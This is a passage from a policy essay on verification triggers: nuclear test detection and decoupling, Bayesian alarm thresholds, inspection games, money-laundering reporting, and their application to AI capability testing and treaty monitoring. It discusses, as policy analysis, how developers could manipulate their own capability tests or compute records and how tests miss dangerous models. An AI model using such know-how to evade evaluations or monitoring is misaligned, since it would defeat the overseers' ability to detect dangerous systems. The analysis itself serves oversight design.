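Magnitude 2.75 corresponds to an ordinary explosion of about 20 tons under the National Research Council's formula for stable regions. If China had decoupled the explosion in hard rock by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been 400 to 800 tons. A larger factor would require salt. Rodgers and Bermudez write in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that Lop Nur is suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but the council had listed it among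 the test sites without thick enough salt.

Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test. They found no significant changes, but the site is large and China could have tested elsewhere. They concluded that the images neither supported nor disproved the accusation. The United States may have better evidence that it has not released.

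Decoupling makes such disputes hard to resolve because a weak signal could come from a successfully muffled test or from an innocent country. China could not clear itself through the test-ban treaty's inspections because the treaty is not in force.

### Who has to cooperate

The triggers differ in whose help a manipulator needs, what the manipulation costs and whether anyone else is likely to notice.

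| Trigger | Whose cooperation the manipulator needs | Main cost | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic readings from abroad | A crew of miners, engineers and weapons scientists | A huge cavity and a smaller, less useful test | Excavation, escaping gas or weak waves |
| A developer's own capability test | The few employees who design and run it | Little money, but the company learns less about its model | Very little, unless an employee talks |
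| A developer's own compute count | The staff who keep the records | Little | A mismatch with the company's chips and electricity use |
| Compute metered by a data centre | The operator, or nobody if the developer divides the run | A bribe, or slower training | Inconsistent records at different operators |
| An employee's complaint | The employee | A bribe, or a threat that may cost nothing | Nothing if she stays silent |
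| An accusation by a rival | Nobody | Damage to the accuser's reputation if someone exposes it | The accusation, but not the motive |

These comparisons support the claim that exogenous triggers are harder to manipulate, at least for nuclear explosions of more than a few kilotons. Corrupting one person would not be enough to hide such an explosion. The treaty's plan includes 50 primary seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones. The National Research Council describes safeguards that include encryption, data authentication, intrusion detectors and regular backups, and any member can keep its own copy of the data. A government might tamper with one of the auxiliary stations it supports on its territory, but stations elsewhere would still record the explosion.

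Monitors can also improve their methods after an evader has chosen its own. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). A government that built a cavity to hide a nuclear test from today's instruments might face better ones by the time it was ready. It also could not erase recordings that other countries had stored, and seismologists might reanalyse them years later.

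A report would be harder to prevent than a measurement when the dangerous activity produces too weak a signal. Seismographs are almost useless for detecting nuclear experiments with yields of less than a ton, however honest their operators are, but an employee who worked on such an experiment could reveal it. An employee could also reveal that a developer had trained a dangerous model with too little computation to attract attention.

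Outside measurement also fails when the bound party controls access to what is being measured, as a developer does when a government institute tests its unreleased model. Because the result would look independent, outsiders might trust it more than the developer's own test. A weak outside test could therefore do more harm than one the developer openly runs itself.

Even a signal that nobody can fake offers little protection if the party bound by the commitment has influenced the threshold. Before the 1974 treaty, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the secretary of defense insisted on 150, and the United States raised its proposal before the Soviet Union had answered. Van der Vink and Paine report that officials considered all three limits easy to monitor from abroad, and that the highest was probably chosen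 because it interfered least with the American weapons programme. The treaty was not due to take effect until 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test larger warheads first.

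## False alarms and missed events

A trigger can raise false alarms or miss events even if nobody tries to manipulate it. Some earthquakes resemble explosions in seismic data, and some harmless models do well on tests of dangerous abilities. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer violations.

### Hit rates and false-alarm rates

A trigger's hit rate is the share of violations that set it off, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that do. A trigger with a hit rate of 90 percent misses 10 percent of violations, whatever its false-alarm rate.

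Suppose an agency gives every suspicious event a score. Innocent events average 50 points and violations average 70, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The agency investigates every event that scores above its threshold.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 98% | 50% |
| 60 points | 84% | 16% |
| 70 points | 50% | 2% |

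Moving the threshold reduces either false alarms or missed events but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better instrument. With an instrument that gave violations an average score of 80 points, for example, a threshold of 65 would catch 93 percent of them and flag only 7 percent of innocent events.

Neither rate gives the chance that a particular alarm is real, because that also depends on how common violations are. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers. If *v* is the share of all events that are violations, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

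chance that an alarm is real = *hv* / (*hv* + *f*(1 − *v*)).

If the threshold is 60 points and 10 of 1,000 events are violations, the agency would get about 8 real alarms and 158 false ones. Only 5 percent of its alarms would be real, even though the trigger would catch 84 percent of violations.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is probably false may still deserve a response. Let *p* be the chance that it is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of ignoring a real violation. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting is cheaper when

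*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, so acting is worthwhile when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing an event is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the agency should act on any alarm with more than a 10 percent chance of being real. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1 percent.

Two governments can agree on the probability that a seismic event was a nuclear test and still disagree about whether to inspect, because they weigh missed tests and needless inspections differently. Better seismographs cannot settle that disagreement. A government that thinks a missed test is 24 times as bad as a needless inspection will want to inspect whenever the probability is above 4 percent, while another that worries about spies and thinks a missed test is only three times as bad will want to wait for 25 percent.

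The rule also assumes that acting on a real violation prevents all the harm. If inspectors would find the evidence only half the time, acting prevents half of *M* on average, and the 10 percent in the earlier example rises to about 18 percent.

### Bayes' rule and the 1960 earthquakes

The table that Kistiakowsky gave American officials in January 1960, preserved with Keeny's memorandum, has enough data to apply Bayes' rule to a test ban. It lists 59 Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 5.00, 8 of which seismologists would fail to identify. Suppose the Soviet Union also conducts one secret test a year above that magnitude, and the stations record it as another unidentified event.

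The test is then one of 60 events, so *v* is 1/60. The hit rate is 1, because by assumption the test always ends up among the unidentified events. The false-alarm rate is 8/59. The formula gives 1/60 divided by (1/60 + 8/60), which is 1/9, because one of the nine unidentified events is the test.

| Events above | Earthquakes a year | Unidentified earthquakes | False-alarm rate | Chance that an unidentified event is the test |
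|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 5.00 | 59 | 8 | 14% | 1 in 9 |
| Magnitude 4.75 | 105 | 25 | 24% | 1 in 26 |
| Magnitude 4.25 | 335 | 245 | 73% | 1 in 246 |

Under the cost rule, inspecting a randomly chosen unidentified event above magnitude 5.00 is worthwhile if a missed test is more than 8 times as bad as a needless inspection. It must be more than 25 times as bad for events above 4.75, and more than 245 times as bad for events above 4.25. Someone who thought a missed test was 50 times as bad as a needless inspection would therefore inspect every unidentified event if the threshold were 5.00 or 4.75, but none if it were 4.25.

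The higher threshold makes each alarm more reliable partly by excluding small tests. An explosion of magnitude 4.5 would not trigger an alarm at a threshold of 5.00, and it would also have been legal under the treaty proposed in 1960.

The three figures also depend on the test appearing among the unidentified events, but a government might muffle its test, or seismologists might mistake it for an earthquake. If the test had only an even chance of appearing, the figures would fall to 1 in 17, 1 in 51 and 1 in 491. If it were certain to appear but the Soviet Union tested once in ten years instead of every year, they would be 1 in 81, 1 in 251 and 1 in 2,451.

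American officials had also overestimated the number of earthquakes. According to later data that Richards and Zavales report, only 10 to 15 Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 would have remained unidentified. The chance that an unidentified event was the test would then have been between 1 in 11 and 1 in 16, rather than 1 in 26, so an alarm would have been stronger evidence of a test than the officials had thought.

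### The Kara Sea event of 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American intelligence had noticed activity at the site around the same time, and US officials suspected a nuclear test. Russia, which had signed the test-ban treaty the year before, said it was an earthquake.

Closer analysis placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. Seismologists also found a weaker event in about the same place some four hours later, which looked like an aftershock. In November the Central Intelligence Agency announced that a panel of outside experts had found that the event was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity on the islands.

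The suspicion had rested on a tremor occurring while a nearby test site was busy. Such a coincidence is weaker evidence the more often the site is busy. If, hypothetically, crews worked there for a quarter of the year, about a quarter of nearby earthquakes would coincide with their work by chance. The tremor's location beneath the open sea was much stronger evidence that it was an earthquake, because a government could hardly have prepared an underground test there without anyone noticing.

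### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

In February 2026, the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020, and the accusation remains unresolved. CTBTO (2026) replied the same day that its monitoring network had recorded nothing that looked like a nuclear test, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this finding.

Eleven days later, CTBTO confirmed that two very small events had occurred at the time of the alleged test. They were too far below the network's 500-tonne limit for it to determine their cause. CTBTO located them about 60 kilometres apart.

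The two statements are compatible. The National Research Council distinguishes detecting an event from identifying it as an explosion or something else. The network had detected the signals but could not identify them.

The United States alleged that China had conducted a test and muffled the explosion. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), the Chinese ambassador in Vienna cited CTBTO's first statement when he rejected the accusation. But the lack of an identified explosion is evidence against a test only if CTBTO's network would probably have identified one. The network would almost certainly not have identified a test that looked like a 20-ton explosion, so the lack of an identification hardly changes the probability that there was a test.

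The American claim also goes further than the public evidence. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the signal came from a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres away, and that Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had other intelligence. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors for nuclear tests, said that the mix of seismic waves fitted an explosion. But the signal was weak and he had data from only one station, so he thought a natural event was still possible. According to Arms Control Today, NORSAR added that earthquakes can produce similar patterns when only one good station records them.

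Suppose that 90 percent of small explosions and 10 percent of small earthquakes produce this pattern at a single station. An analyst who had put the chance of an explosion at 1 percent beforehand should raise it to about 8 percent, and one who had put it at 50 percent should raise it to 90 percent. Both would be reasoning correctly, so they could not settle their disagreement from the recording alone. Even if they were certain it was an explosion, it might not have been nuclear.

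A more sensitive search found more events but did not settle whether the alleged test took place. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) compared the network's recordings with the waveforms of past events in the region, which can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten. He found 12 candidate events on 22 June in a large area around Lop Nur, China's test site. The official bulletin listed only one. It occurred 80 minutes after the alleged test, and Kitov considers it too strong to be mistaken for the test.

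Kitov found 30 candidate events in the three days he examined. Twenty fell within the same nine hours of the day, and most were in places with a history of seismic activity, which suggests that many were mine blasts. Analysts have not yet checked them. The technique could detect a small test that the standard method missed, but someone would first have to rule out mine blasts.

The United States has continued to press its case with China in private. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from September that the two governments had been quietly holding talks about the growing Chinese arsenal, amid American doubts about China's compliance.

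### How the World Bank's pandemic insurance missed Ebola

In both seismic disputes, governments disagreed about what had happened. A trigger can also fail to serve its purpose when everyone agrees on the facts and the measurements are accurate.

In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to insure poor countries against epidemics. Investors received high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met conditions set in advance. These conditions were an exogenous event trigger because they relied on published case and death counts, which neither the investors nor the bank produced. Countries were supposed to get the money early enough to stop an outbreak from spreading.

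For Ebola, the insurance would pay only if the disease killed at least 250 people, at least 20 of them in a second country. An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo killed nearly 2,300 people between August 2018 and June 2020, but neighbouring Uganda had only four confirmed cases, so the insurance paid nothing. Congo did receive about $60 million from a separate cash fund that the World Bank ran alongside the bonds.

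The bonds did not pay out for the outbreak in Congo because they required deaths in a second country, not because anyone had miscounted or cheated. That requirement fitted the West African epidemic of 2014–2016, which killed more than 11,000 people, most of them in three neighbouring countries. In Congo it worked against the purpose of the insurance, because the health workers who stopped the virus at the border also prevented the payment. The bonds paid out about $196 million for COVID-19 in spring 2020, after the disease had reached most of the world.

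Insurers use the term "basis risk" for the risk that a measured condition will not match the loss it stands for. Requiring more conditions tends to increase this risk. If an outbreak that warrants a payment has an 80 percent chance of meeting each of two independent conditions, it has only a 64 percent chance of meeting both. If one condition were dropped, more of these outbreaks would qualify, but investors would demand more interest because there would be more payments.

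California's AI law has a similar weakness. The attack on Hugging Face did not count as a critical safety incident under the law, largely because nobody had died or been injured. More accurate measurement would not have changed the result in either case. Drafters can look for such gaps by testing the wording against past disasters and variations on them, including one in which the first response partly succeeds.

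### Fines for silence

The threshold of a report-driven trigger depends partly on the judgment of the people who file the reports. For example, a bank employee has to decide how suspicious a payment must look before she reports it, and her decision depends on what happens to the bank if she is wrong.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how fines affect a bank's decision whether to report a single payment as possible money laundering. Many countries require banks to report such payments. In the United States, authorities could fine a bank for failing to report a payment that later proved to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

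1. The payment is either laundering or legitimate.
2. The bank can pay to check it. If it does, it gets a high or low signal, which is usually but not always right.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

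In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 payments are laundering. The signal is right 80 percent of the time, so it is high for 80 of those 100 payments and for 180 of the 900 legitimate ones. Checking a payment costs $20 and filing a report costs $50. The government uncovers the truth about 10 percent of the payments that the bank does not report.

A payment with a low signal has a 2.7 percent chance of being laundering (20 out of 740). If the bank doesn't report it, the bank has a 0.27 percent chance of being fined. Once the fine exceeds $18,500, the expected fine is more than the $50 cost of a report, so the bank reports even the payments it believes are innocent. If the fine is below $4,125, the bank saves money by not checking at all.

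| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 payments | Share of reports that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $4,125 | Checks nothing | 0 | None |
| $4,125 to $18,500 | Reports high signals | 260 | 31% |
| Above $18,500 | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10% |

A government with enough staff to investigate 260 payments would find 80 cases of laundering if the bank reported selectively. If heavy fines led the bank to report every payment, the hit rate of the reports would rise to 100 percent, but the government would have to pick 260 payments at random and would find about 26 cases, the same as if it had received no reports.

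Takáts recommends lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, raising the cost of a report to $100 would double the fine at which the bank starts to report everything. The model also implies that fines should fall when the crime becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more and a silent bank will be more likely to be caught. If the chance of discovery doubled to 20 percent, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of $9,250. The published article (Takáts 2011) keeps both recommendations.

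American data loosely fit the model. FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, imposed fines of $0.1 million in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks rose by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and 45,000 a year afterwards, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not they suspected anything, to stay out of trouble. But prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN imposed its first fines, although other penalties had been rising since 1996. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

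### What happened when Italy inspected its banks

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) tested more carefully whether pressure on banks weakens their reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* followed 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which were inspected. It compared the change in each inspected bank's reports with the change at similar uninspected banks.

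Banks filed about twice as many reports after an inspection as before, but most of that increase was not due to the inspections. The estimated effect, based on a comparison with similar banks, was an 18 percent increase. This effect came mainly from inspections that led to disciplinary action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine. Reporting changed much less at banks where inspectors took no action.

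Italy's financial intelligence unit rates the risk of each report from 0 to 5. If banks had been filing weak reports to protect themselves, the share with high ratings should have fallen. But reports with low and high ratings increased by similar amounts, and the high-risk share did not change significantly. The banks also rated the reports themselves, and they filed 17 percent more that they rated high-risk but only 7 percent more that they rated low-risk. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks may have become better at spotting risky payments, or may only have wanted to look better.

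The Italian results could still fit the model, which predicts that pressure helps until it becomes excessive, because Italian banks may have been under moderate pressure. The study also measures the risk ratings of reports, not convictions, and the authorities did not randomly select the banks they inspected. But it is good evidence against assuming that any increase in enforcement will overwhelm investigators with worthless reports.

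AI developers are probably closer to reporting too little than too much. A legislator who wanted more reports could therefore start with inspections and moderate penalties, and watch whether the share of useful reports falls. A large fine for every unreported anomaly, with no penalty for pointless reports, would give developers the same incentive to over-report as the banks in the last row of the table.

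### An example with AI models

In this illustrative example, developers release 40 advanced models a year, two of which can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. An outside institute tests each model before release, and if a test raises an alarm, the developer must add safeguards. The institute can set the passing score at one of three levels.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms a year | False alarms a year | Missed models a year | Chance that an alarm is real |
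|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 61% |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 32% |
| Low | 98% | 30% | 2.0 | 11.4 | 0.04 | 15% |

If needless safeguards cost $50 million and missing a dangerous model causes an average of $1 billion in harm, adding safeguards is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 50/1,050, or 4.8 percent. After an alarm at any of the three thresholds, the chance is higher than that. For example, two out of three alarms at the medium threshold are false, but a developer should still add the safeguards when one occurs.

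The medium threshold is best because errors would cost about $390 million a year, compared with $840 million at the high threshold and $610 million at the low one. If a missed model caused $10 billion in harm, the low threshold would be best, with errors costing about $1 billion a year, compared with $2.2 billion at the medium threshold and $8 billion at the high one.

If each miss cost $10 billion, using the test at the medium threshold would be worse than skipping it and adding safeguards to every model. Safeguards for the 38 harmless models would cost $1.9 billion, while errors with the test would cost $2.2 billion. A model that passed would still have about a 0.6 percent chance of being dangerous, and adding safeguards is worthwhile above 0.5 percent. A passing score is a reason to omit safeguards only if the test misses few enough dangerous models.

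These results depend heavily on how many models are dangerous. If 20 of the 40 models were dangerous, the same medium threshold would produce 18 real alarms and 2 false ones, so 90 percent of alarms would be correct instead of 32 percent. The threshold would also miss two dangerous models a year instead of one every five years. Earthquakes occur at a roughly steady rate over decades, but the share of dangerous AI models could rise because each generation is more capable than the last. An institute that judged its alarms by last year's record could therefore dismiss alarms that had become more reliable.

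### Dozens of releases instead of hundreds of earthquakes

With 40 releases a year, an authority could look into every alarm. At the medium threshold it would have five or six alarms, compared with the 245 unexplained earthquakes above magnitude 4.25, so a fairly high false-alarm rate would be easier to tolerate.

Measuring the error rates would be much harder. If a test has caught every dangerous model so far, its true miss rate may still be high. Suppose the miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent. The chance of catching all of *n* dangerous models is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest miss rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of a perfect record is

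*m* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

| Dangerous models, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |

At two dangerous models a year, the institute would need more than 14 years of perfect results to show that its test misses no more than 10 percent of them. By then the models would have little in common with the first ones it tested. It could not simply pool results from different companies either, because they may set different thresholds for the same danger, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

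Nuclear monitoring has the same problem with rare events, but it has better ways to deal with it. CTBTO says its network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. Alone, that record would be consistent with a miss rate of 39 percent. But seismologists also know how waves weaken with distance, and they can check their instruments against thousands of earthquakes. They can also set off a chemical explosion of known size, as the United States did in the experiment The Straits Times reported.

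An institute that tests AI could do something similar by training some models to have a harmless skill as difficult as the dangerous one, and measuring how often its testers found it. This would produce many more known cases. The result would apply to real models only if the planted skill was about as hard to find as a real dangerous one, and nobody has a theory of AI capabilities as dependable as the physics of seismic waves.

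The errors may also be correlated. In the example, the medium threshold has a 10 percent chance of missing each dangerous model. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing both models in a year is 1 percent. If they come from a single flaw in the test, present in one year out of ten, the chance is 10 percent. The average number of misses is the same in both cases, but with a shared flaw, a second model's passing score would give no reassurance about the test that passed the first.

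An authority that does not know the error rates can still find out whether its decision depends on them. Suppose it can estimate only that 2 to 10 percent of models are dangerous, the hit rate is 50 to 95 percent and the false-alarm rate is 5 to 20 percent. The chance that an alarm is real could then be between 4.9 and 68 percent. If needless safeguards cost $50 million and a miss costs $1 billion, acting is worthwhile when that chance is above 4.8 percent, so the authority should act on every alarm, wherever the true rates fall within these ranges. If the response is instead a long pause that costs $500 million, acting is worthwhile only when the chance is above 33 percent, and the right decision depends on error rates that nobody has measured.

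## Choosing what to investigate, and combining the two triggers

An authority that can make only a handful of inspections a year, too few to act on every alarm, needs a way to choose among alarms as well as a threshold. It can use reports and secret intelligence to choose. The American outline of January 1963 combined the two kinds of trigger in this way. A tremor made a place eligible for inspection, and the opposing side then chose which eligible places to visit, without having to disclose its reasons.

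### Keeny's argument for letting the other side choose

Keeny, a member of Kistiakowsky's staff, had made the case for this arrangement in January 1960, when he criticised the Pentagon's plan to inspect every large unidentified event. Keeny wrote that if the United States chose which Soviet events to inspect, it could use "all sources of covert intelligence" as well as common sense about geography and geology. A tremor in an empty valley where an informant had reported drilling would deserve a visit before one on a well-known fault. The Soviet government did not know how good American intelligence was, so it could not predict which events the inspectors would ignore. Keeny expected this uncertainty alone to deter cheating.

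The Pentagon objected that letting East and West each pick their own targets would weaken the authority of the international control organisation. Keeny replied that the organisation would benefit, because it would no longer have to debate whether each inspection was justified. The objection was also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own paper, which included a fallback plan that let the United States and Britain select the Soviet events themselves if Moscow rejected the American criteria.

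American negotiators originally proposed random selection because they assumed that neither side would let its opponent choose. By 1960 the Soviet Union had suggested letting the opponent choose.

### How much coverage deters a violator

Simple probabilities support Keeny's view that inspecting only some events can deter a government that needs several tests. If inspectors visit a random 20 percent of events, a single secret test has an 80 percent chance of escaping a visit. The chance that all five of five tests escape is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent, so inspectors have about a 67 percent chance of visiting at least one.

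| Secret tests | 10% of events inspected | 20% inspected | 40% inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% | 78% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 92% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% | 99% |

Intelligence lets a government inspect a larger share of suspicious events, which corresponds to moving right in this table. If informal seismic evidence halved the number of events worth suspecting, as Keeny expected, inspectors who could previously visit 20 percent of the events could visit 40 percent of the suspicious ones, provided seismologists had not mistakenly discarded a real test.

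Weak inspections have the same effect as inspecting fewer events. If inspectors find the evidence only half the time, visiting 20 percent of events catches no more tests than visiting 10 percent and always finding it.

The argument is much weaker when one violation is enough, because a developer that releases a single dangerous model, or loses control of its weights once, faces only the odds in the top row.

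### The inspection game

The table assumes that inspectors choose at random and that the violator ignores what they do. A real violator would watch the inspectors and wait for a good moment to cheat. Dresher (1962) modelled this as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum. In the game, an inspector may examine a fixed number of items or natural events, such as seismic events under a test ban.

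In the simplest version, events occur one at a time, and at each one the inspector decides whether to use an inspection while the violator decides whether to cheat. The violator gains 1 by cheating undetected, loses 1 if caught, and gets 0 for obeying the rules. The inspector's payoffs are the reverse.

Suppose there are two events and one inspection. If the inspector always used it on the first event, the violator would wait for the second. If the inspector always saved it, the violator would cheat at once. The inspector's best plan is to inspect the first event one time in three:

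- A violator that cheats at the first event has a one-third chance of losing 1 and a two-thirds chance of gaining 1, so it expects to gain 1/3.
- A violator that waits has a one-third chance of seeing the inspection used up, after which it can safely cheat and gain 1. Otherwise the inspector still has the inspection for the last event, and the violator obeys. It again expects to gain 1/3.

The violator cannot do better by changing its timing. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution that includes Dresher's. With *n* events, *m* inspections, one intended violation and equal stakes, the value of the game to the inspector is

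*v* = −C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)],

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. For two events and one inspection, this is −1/(1 + 2), or −1/3.

With 25 eligible events and 5 inspections, the value is −0.62 (−42,504/68,406), and the inspector should visit the first event with a probability of 19 percent. With 8 events and 5 inspections, the value is −0.10 (−21/219), and the probability of visiting the first event rises to 45 percent.

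These are the numbers of unidentified Soviet earthquakes above magnitudes 4.75 and 5.00 in Kistiakowsky's table. Raising the threshold would therefore have made the same five inspections far more effective against the tests still prohibited. Intelligence good enough to rule out 17 of the 25 events would have had the same effect without legalising larger explosions.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how much the number of inspections mattered in 1963. With 12 eligible events, which is within the range of the later earthquake data, a violator's expected gain would be 0.55 with three inspections, 0.29 with five and 0.10 with seven. By this measure, the difference between Khrushchev's three and Kennedy's seven was substantial, although the treaty they were discussing had no threshold and would have made many more events eligible. The formula does not determine how small the expected gain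 must be for a treaty to be worth signing.

### What the game assumes

Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, retell the story with a customs inspector and a smuggler, which makes its assumptions easy to see. The smuggler knows how many inspections there are and learns of each one as it happens. Both players know how many opportunities remain. An inspection always catches a violation in progress but cannot uncover a past one.

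That last assumption fits a customs post better than a nuclear test, whose radioactive debris stays in the ground. Inspectors also can't know in advance how many earthquakes will occur in a year. Von Stengel suggests extending the model to a random number of suspicious events and to inspections that sometimes produce wrong results.

Von Stengel shows that the inspector's best plan depends on how many events and inspections remain, not on how many violations the other side intends, so the assumption of a single violation is less restrictive than it seems. An inspector can follow the same plan without knowing whether earlier cheating went unnoticed, provided that the penalty for each violation is in fixed proportion to the gain from it.

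Von Stengel's version also lets the reward differ from one successful violation to the next, so it can represent Keeny's point about repeated tests. Suppose a government gains nothing from its first four secret tests and 1 from the fifth. With 25 events and 5 inspections, its expected gain falls from 0.62 to 0.23, because inspectors have four chances to stop the series before the fifth test.

The game leaves out intelligence altogether. All the events look alike to the inspector, whose only advantage is unpredictability.

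### Announcing a random schedule

An inspector can do better by announcing that it will inspect at random with a given probability. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, noticed that the inspector can say this openly, while the other side cannot openly threaten to cheat because it has promised to obey.

Maschler's version drops the assumption that one side's loss is the other's gain. A caught violation is bad for the inspector too, because the treaty has failed to prevent cheating. If it is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one, then with 25 events and 5 inspections, the inspector's expected loss is 0.90 without an announcement and 0.62 with one. The violator's expected gain is 0.62 in both cases.

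The inspector gains because the announced odds leave the violator indifferent between cheating now and waiting, and raising them very slightly would make waiting better. The violator therefore obeys while any inspections remain and cheats once they have run out. But the violator must be able to check the random draw, because the inspector would prefer to save its inspections while the violator is obeying, and a violator that expected this would cheat earlier.

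William Foster also worried about running out of inspections in 1963, objecting that one of only three would have to stay in reserve. The State Department's record of the meeting gives no calculation to support this. In von Stengel's solution, an inspector with one inspection left and equal stakes gives each remaining event the same chance of inspection, except the last, which gets twice that chance, rather than simply holding the inspection in reserve.

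A treaty could avoid the problem by replacing the fixed number of inspections with a lottery for each event, which von Stengel mentions as a possible extension. If every event had a 20 percent chance of inspection, a violator would expect to gain 0.60, almost the same as with five inspections for 25 events, but waiting would no longer help it. If the penalty for being caught were more than four times the gain from escaping, a violator would expect to lose by cheating. Under a fixed quota, a penalty nine times the gain would still leave it an expected gain of about 0.05, because it could wait in case the inspections ran out.

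A lottery cannot guarantee the host a maximum number of visits. With 25 events, there would be a 5 percent chance of nine or more visits, which a government that feared spies would have disliked. A lottery also makes no use of intelligence. An authority that has intelligence could use it to choose some inspections and draw the rest by lot, so that even an event it considers innocent has some chance of being inspected.

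### How outside events protect informants

If only a tip could have triggered an inspection, the inspection proves that somebody talked. A tremor that has already made the site eligible for inspection gives inspectors a public reason to be there, so they do not have to give any other reason.

How much this helps depends on how often inspectors visit without a tip. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that one of its officials has told a foreign power about a secret test. If inspectors follow every tip and otherwise visit 20 percent of eligible events, their arrival should raise the government's suspicion from 50 to 83 percent. If they follow only 40 percent of tips, it should rise to 67 percent, which makes the official safer but leaves most tips unused. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, an authority faces a similar choice when it decides how often to investigate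 without a complaint.

Governments have the same worry about their own sources. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' nuclear violations but hold back because they might expose how they obtained it. Their remedy is an international organisation that can act on such information while keeping it secret. The 1963 outline would have made even this confidential sharing unnecessary, because the Executive Officer certified the tremor and never needed to see the intelligence. An American government that had intercepted a message could have chosen an event to investigate without showing the message to anyone.

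Under the 1963 arrangement, a tip could not trigger an inspection unless an instrument had also recorded something. Inspectors could not have visited a site because a defector described a test muffled well enough to escape detection. A treaty that relies on outside events therefore also needs a way to act on a report alone, even if it sets a higher standard for doing so.

### Two proposals for an AI treaty

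Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University, who recommended automatic triggers after studying inspection clauses, propose a Global AI Monitoring Network that would use both kinds of trigger. The network would collect data on electricity use, semiconductor exports and cloud computing patterns, along with readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site after an anomaly, at a member state's request or as part of a routine programme for the largest facilities. Certain anomalies in computing use would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

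Some of these signals are more independent than others, because a developer controls the readings it volunteers but not its electricity supplier's meter. If the treaty binds a government that runs the national grid, even the electricity data may come from the party under suspicion.

The group leaves open how large an anomaly must be to trigger an inspection. The test-ban scientists split on the same question in 1959, and it may be harder to answer for AI. The group points out that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, not just whether a banned substance was present. Inspections would also require experts whom AI companies pay several times what arms inspectors earn.

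The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people, has proposed much stricter rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold, and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility.

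The draft supplements these measurements with reports. Employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and officials could report violations, anonymously if they wished. Governments would have to protect them and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting. The drafters also considered paying informants, but noted that this might look like paying citizens to defect.

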